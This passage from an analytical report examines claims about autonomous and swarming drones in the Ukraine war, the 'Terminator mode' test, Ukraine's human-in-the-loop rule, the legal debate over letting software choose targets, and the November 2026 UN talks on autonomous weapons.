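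Swarmer's sales are small. razomua.media's *Swarmer heads to Nasdaq* reports revenue of $310,000 and a loss of $8.5 million for 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was $216,400, up 57 percent on a year earlier, and the loss was $7.3 million, according to *Ukrainian drone software developer Swarmer increased loss to $7.3 million*. Alex Fink, the company's president, told investors in May that revenue generally depends on when customers deploy and activate the software rather than on when they sign contracts (call transcribed by MarketBeat, 2026). Revenue this low would then mean that customers had activated few paid copies. At a hypothetical price of $100 per drone, $310,000 would cover 3,100 drones. Revenue would not include copies that Swarmer gave away, so low sales don't prove that combat use was rare, but they don't support the idea that swarms have become common.

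In interviews in spring 2026, Kupriienko said cooperative autonomy had not yet become widespread, which is close to what CSIS wrote a year before. He said Swarmer had spent the previous six or seven months preparing its software for operational use on small drones, starting with groups of ten or more FPVs. Those groups would be larger than the group of eight the officer had mentioned, but Kupriienko was describing development work, not an attack. He also said a swarm could include up to 690 drones. *Drone Swarms Go to War* had already given that number as the software's design limit, at a time when the largest test had involved 25. Kryzhanivska, who interviewed him and reviewed his other interviews, saw clear progress but found nobody willing to predict when swarms would fully arrive.

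By September 2026 Swarmer had agreed to buy Ratel Robotics, a Ukrainian maker of ground robots, for up to $224 million, according to Militarnyi's *Swarmer Acquires Ukrainian UGV Manufacturer Ratel Robotics* (2026). The purchase was still pending in November, when Swarmer (2026) announced plans to sell complete systems as well as software. Kupriienko had said in the spring that navigation remained a major obstacle to real autonomy for ground robots.

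In interviews, Kupriienko has revealed more about control than about scale. He said a human can step in when a single drone goes wrong, but with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible", so designers have to prepare for failures in advance. This is hard to reconcile with an operator being able to abort the mission, unless aborting works only for small groups or only for the mission as a whole. Sharing data can also spread mistakes, because a scout that mislabels a vehicle passes the error on to every bomber. When the Ukrainian outlet NV asked about such chains of wrong decisions, Kupriienko agreed that mistakes were possible and said Swarmer tests its software much as carmakers test self-driving cars.

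Kupriienko also described a scenario that goes beyond the trench attack, in which ten drones are sent into an area with orders to find and strike any tanks or electronic warfare systems there. He compared this to a "kill box", a NATO term for an area in which forces may fire under agreed conditions, and said whoever assigns the task must make sure no civilians are inside. In his view, the drones would not decide for themselves, because they would follow priorities set in advance.

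By the US definition, however, this would be an autonomous weapon system. The person would choose the area and the types of target, while the software would choose which objects to attack and the drones would divide them up. Kupriienko's comparison with the Grad rocket launcher helps to settle who is responsible, but a Grad rocket does not distinguish tanks from other vehicles. His example of ten drones was hypothetical.

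### One pilot, several drones

Ukrainian units can also operate with fewer pilots without using swarms. Lasar's Group, which flies heavy bomber drones, uses route-planning software to assign up to five bombers to one pilot, Euromaidan Press reported. The targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres away, a flight of more than 25 minutes each way. The software handles the journey, and the pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike.

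If each strike takes five minutes of the pilot's time, five bombers need 25 minutes out of a round trip of at least 50, so one pilot can handle all five as long as they arrive one after another. This is multi-drone control, because software handles the long flights but the pilot still lines up every strike, and the account does not describe the bombers dividing tasks among themselves. It probably saves the most pilot time on long routes, since a pilot whose target is five minutes away has little time to spare for another drone.

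On 6 November 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* described how the Da Vinci Wolves battalion of the 59th Brigade, part of the Unmanned Systems Forces, uses groups of cargo drones to supply positions at the front. An operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. They take off one after another and fly to the destination without GPS. The operator sees them all in a single interface, can switch between them with one click, and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

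The software has therefore taken over route planning and most of the flying, while a person still chooses the destination and completes each delivery. The ministry does not describe the drones making decisions among themselves. One system plans all the routes, so a drone could avoid its neighbours without exchanging data with them. The ministry accurately calls this "multi-drone control" and does not claim in its article that the drones form a swarm.

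The ministry is less careful about jamming. It calls the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare because they fly without GPS, but it also credits "secure communications" with keeping them on course. Flying without GPS protects a drone only from jamming of satellite signals. If its navigation or final approach depends on a radio link, jamming that link could still stop the delivery, even if the link is designed to resist interference.

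The ministry says the battalion's deliveries doubled within a month, but it doesn't give the number before or after. It also doesn't say whether the battalion received more drones or crews, or had better weather. The ministry and Brave1 are working to expand the technology, which gives them a reason to publicise a good month. Deliveries per operator over several months, along with the number of drones flown and lost, would show how much of the increase came from the software.

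## Claims that drones chose and killed on their own, and the rules on human control

An operator still takes over the Da Vinci Wolves' cargo drones for the final minutes. A government minister and a drone manufacturer have described attack drones that use software to find a target and then strike it without an operator. The evidence for both claims comes almost entirely from people with an interest in Ukraine's drone programme.

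### The "mother drone"

In May 2025 Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, announced that a Ukrainian "mother drone" had entered combat. He said it carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres and releases them to find targets by themselves. The maker, Strategy Force Solutions, said its software navigates with cameras and other sensors and does the work of a pilot.

The range makes autonomy useful but doesn't prove that it was used. Because the Earth curves, a drone flying at *h* metres drops out of radio sight of a 10-metre mast at roughly 4.1(√*h* + √10) kilometres, or about 140 kilometres for a drone at 1,000 metres. Beyond that, a pilot needs a relay aircraft or a satellite link, but could still choose the target with either one. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked far more distant air bases in Operation Spiderweb with drones that had human operators.

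Wreckage or video could confirm how far the mother drone flew and what its attack drones hit. Outsiders would need the software or the flight records to learn who or what picked the targets, and the maker and the military control both.

The best outside check on Fedorov's claim is *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, though it doesn't discuss the mother drone. It describes a genuinely autonomous drone as one that receives a goal, plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target and chooses how to strike, which is close to what Fedorov had announced a year before. Bondar and Mande concluded that "despite the marketing noise" nobody had fielded such a system. If they are right, the mother drone's attack drones either do less than Fedorov said or have flown too rarely to count as fielded.

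Their verdict is not entirely firm, though. They say Russia has come closest with its V2U drone, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine.

### Ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode"

*New Scientist* published a more specific claim on 10 June 2026, in an article by Matthew Sparkes. His source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of the manufacturer Aero Center, who spoke at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy.

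Kokhanovskyy said the Ukrainian military had tested ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. According to dev.ua's retelling in *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the drones were programmed to fly 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Human pilots then flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

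If that is what happened, the quadcopters met the US definition of an autonomous weapon system, because software chose whom to attack within an area that a person had chosen.

It is unclear from the published accounts whether Kokhanovskyy saw the test himself. They name no unit and include no footage, and Kyiv has not confirmed that the test took place. The people who flew the inspection drones saw only the aftermath. Artillery and piloted drones were also hitting people and vehicles on that part of the front, so a burnt-out truck is weak evidence of which weapon hit it. Gerald Mako points out in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that weapons without a data link may leave no video or operator logs. Without such records, it is very hard to verify this attack, which would be the first of its kind.

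The ten drones hit at most three targets, two soldiers and a truck, and one drone could have hit all three if the soldiers were in or beside the truck. If no target took more than one drone, between one and three of the ten succeeded, a rate of 10 to 30 percent. Nobody has said where the remaining drones went. CSIS's interviewees gave a success rate of 10 to 20 percent for ordinary piloted FPV flights. One flight of ten drones cannot establish a success rate, but it doesn't support Kokhanovskyy's other remark about the method: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

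It is also unclear how the drones knew where to start searching. A drone that relied only on motion sensors, with the small error from the earlier example, would be 1.8 kilometres off after ten minutes, more than a third of a 5-kilometre flight. Cameras or satellite signals could have corrected this, but the accounts don't mention either. The drones' location matters because Kokhanovskyy's assurance applied only to whatever was in "this particular area".

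Dev.ua adds that reports in 2023 already described Ukrainian drones finding and attacking vehicles, though not infantry, without human help. Vehicles usually have people in them, so if those reports were accurate, software may have chosen targets and killed people before the Chasiv Yar test.

Mako calls the ten quadcopters a "small swarm", but Kokhanovskyy is not reported to have said that they shared information or divided up targets. He said there was "no connection to the drone at all", though he may have meant only the connection to an operator. On the available evidence, they were ten drones flying at the same time.

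The claim became firmer as others repeated it. The *New Scientist* headline, reproduced in Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), states the deaths as fact, but the summary beneath it attributes the account to a senior industry figure. Two days after the article, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) wrote that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) called them the first confirmed case of AI causing deaths in combat. None of these added a witness account, and in August UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* still described Kokhanovskyy's statements as the only evidence.

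The test is plausible because it would have required only recognition software, terminal guidance and a timer, and Kokhanovskyy didn't claim a spectacular result. GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reports that Bondar said in March 2025 that "killer robots" were not yet deployed in Ukraine. One secret test is compatible with that statement because it is not a deployment. The deaths are less certain than the test, and "first" is the weakest part of the claim. UN experts had already suggested that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone might have hunted fighters by itself in Libya in 2020, though they didn't establish that it had killed anyone.

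A Russian case from 2026 has better physical evidence. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of a drone that had killed three people and found an Nvidia computer module with readable object-recognition code. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that Nvidia doesn't sell the module in Russia but resellers do. Code from a wreck can show what the drone was able to do, but it doesn't settle whether anyone was steering it on that flight. The investigators also work for the country the drone attacked.

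### Ukraine's rule and the pressure on it

Ukraine says that people decide on attacks. Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) describes this as a principle of keeping a human in the loop, and UNITED24 Media attributes a more specific rule to the defence ministry. But UNITED24 Media also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the rule is an internal instruction. None of the press accounts cites a published order, and they disagree about what the rule covers.

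| Account | The rule as described |
|---|---|
| dev.ua | No AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel |
| Tom's Hardware | No fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans |
| Small Wars Journal | No AI in the final stage of interception |
| UNITED24 Media | No fully autonomous operation; a human verifies the target in the final stage |
| Reuters | A human in the loop on combat decisions |

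Taken literally, a ban on AI in the final stage would outlaw terminal guidance, which Ukrainian forces buy and use, so the rule probably concerns who chooses or approves the target. It is unclear whether the rule protects only people on foot or also truck drivers, and whether it applies to drones that attack other drones.

It is also unclear when the rule began. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* found that the government had refused to regulate military AI, which let developers respond quickly to conditions at the front. If that was still the case when the ten quadcopters flew, the test may not have broken any rule.

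Kokhanovskyy says restrictions have kept the project from going further. An academic who spoke to *New Scientist* suggested instead that the attack must have shown it was more effective to keep humans in the loop. The attack used ten drones to hit a truck and a couple of soldiers, which would fit that explanation too. Kokhanovskyy wants the rule changed, which would open a market for companies like his.

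Other officials at the embassy event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, Tom's Hardware reported. Any change would affect most of the fighting, since drones account for more than 95 percent of strikes by Fedorov's count (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, has explained why the rule may become harder to keep. He told AP (2026) in April that "the future belongs to autonomous systems" and that AI could automate parts of the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. In June he told Reuters that AI systems could eventually outpace people, who would then slow decisions down. He asked how people would keep up with the decisions that autonomous systems propose.

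Tsvok did not call for removing people and still spoke of systems that "propose", but his argument weakens the case for a human in the loop whenever the other side is faster. If Russia gained a few seconds per attack by letting software approve it, Ukraine would have a reason to do the same. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that such incentives will completely displace human targeting.

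### Interceptors

The argument from speed is strongest for drones that hunt other drones. Ukraine has developed several such interceptors, including Octopus, which Britain agreed to help mass-produce, and Zerov-8, which The Fourth Law presents as autonomous. A Shahed carries no crew, so an interceptor can pick one out and ram it without targeting a person.

An interceptor might still hit a Ukrainian drone or a crewed aircraft, and debris from a correct hit falls on whatever is below. But software can spot a propeller-driven aircraft against the sky more easily than it can tell a soldier from a farmer among trees.

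The US definition doesn't depend on what the weapon attacks, so an interceptor that picks its own targets is also an autonomous weapon system. An army could therefore field autonomous weapons on a large scale without letting software target people. This is one reason the wording of Ukraine's rule matters. Dev.ua's version would let interceptors act alone, while UNITED24 Media's would require a person to verify each target.

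Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs a human only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal. If all 64 reached their targets within ten minutes, one operator would have about nine seconds for each approval. That may be enough to recognise a Shahed on a screen, but it would be a poor safeguard if somebody later adapted the system to attack people on the ground.

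### The dispute over letting software choose

The legal objection begins with distinction, the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. Commanders must also take precautions to spare civilians and judge whether the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military gain, a test called proportionality. Mako argues that these duties require human judgment as well as fast data processing.

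The law protects wounded soldiers who can no longer fight, soldiers who are surrendering, and medics. A weapon described by the words "Everything it sees will be killed" does not distinguish them from other people, and a small recognition model may label them all "person". A commander could answer that the area contained only Russian fighters, much as Kupriienko of Swarmer compared a swarm's search area to a kill box. That answer holds only if the commander knows who is there, nobody else enters during the flight, and the drones search the right place. Even then, soldiers could surrender after launch.

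Critics also ask who would answer for an unlawful killing. Mako lists the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state. Commanders remain legally responsible for the weapons they use, but it is hard to prove what a commander knew about the software and why the software attacked, especially when no video survives. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants international rules to require systems that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and to apply the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Without that word, a state could argue that software had exercised the judgment.

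One academic who commented on the Terminator test called it horrendous and a theft of human dignity. On this view, it is wrong to let a machine decide that a person should die even if it always picks lawful targets, so better recognition software would not answer the objection. Someone who judges weapons only by whom they kill won't be persuaded, and might prefer an accurate machine to an exhausted pilot.

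Defenders of Ukraine's approach reply that a country fighting for its existence cannot accept limits that its enemy ignores. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a state under existential threat "will use whatever means possible". He was predicting behaviour, not saying that it is lawful, and humanitarian law still applies in wars of survival.

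Jamming is the more practical argument for letting software choose targets, because a drone with no link cannot receive a pilot's approval. But terminal guidance and fibre-optic cables both work despite jamming and leave the choice to a pilot. The argument for letting software choose is stronger where no pilot can see the target in time, as when a mother drone releases its attack drones 300 kilometres away, or where there are too few pilots.

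Hoskins also doubts that a human in the loop provides much protection. He calls the idea "a nonsensical argument", because operators are nearly always under pressure to defer to a system that seems faster and more authoritative. Figures on how often Ukrainian operators reject a proposed target would help to test this. A very low rejection rate could mean either that the software is very good or that approval is a formality, and distinguishing the two would require checking the approved targets.

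### Command software

Bondar and Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy* that the dispute should not focus on the individual drone, as it has so far, because the more important choices are moving into the software that directs many drones. Such software combines information from sensors, builds a picture of the battlefield and assigns tasks. Ukraine's version, Delta, takes in drone video, data from satellites and acoustic sensors, and civilians' reports. Bondar and Mande propose that the term "autonomous weapon system" should also cover command software that meets the same test.

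Suppose command software ranks fifty possible targets and sends the top one to a pilot, who flies an FPV drone into it by remote control. The drone has no autonomy, and the pilot can refuse the target. But the pilot never sees the other forty-nine, so the software has done much of the selecting. The attack would still satisfy a rule that required human control only in the final stage.

CSIS says such software "will soon" select and attack targets without a human operator in the loop, but it doesn't claim that Delta already does. Tsvok also plans a larger role for software, with a single operating system that recommends decisions at every level from front-line units to strategic command. He expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the fighting continues.

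Bondar and Mande write that the US rules should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a program that plans supply routes or labels vehicles on a map, so the category would no longer single out the systems that replace human decisions. Their formal definition is narrower and avoids this problem, but it leaves out software that only makes recommendations, even if people accept nearly all of them.

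In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, the US president ordered the defence secretary to update the directive containing the American definition within 90 days and to review the directive every year.

### The UN conference of November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In August 2026, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, named Ukraine as a place where such weapons were already in use. It urged governments to open treaty negotiations that November at the Geneva review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. All 128 parties to the convention must agree to any decision.

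Most governments at the conference supported negotiating a binding agreement. On 21 November they settled for a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), at about two in the morning on the last night of the talks, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both parts of that wording, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that supports a treaty, also blames the United States. Diplomats quoted by *The Guardian* accused Russia of deliberate delay but described the Americans as looking for a compromise,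 according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report.

The same summary lists Ukraine among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, but doesn't specify whether it would accept binding limits. Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement, according to the summary. General humanitarian law still applies to Ukraine's drones, but the only reported limit written specifically for them is the defence ministry's rule, which Ukraine can loosen without other countries' consent.
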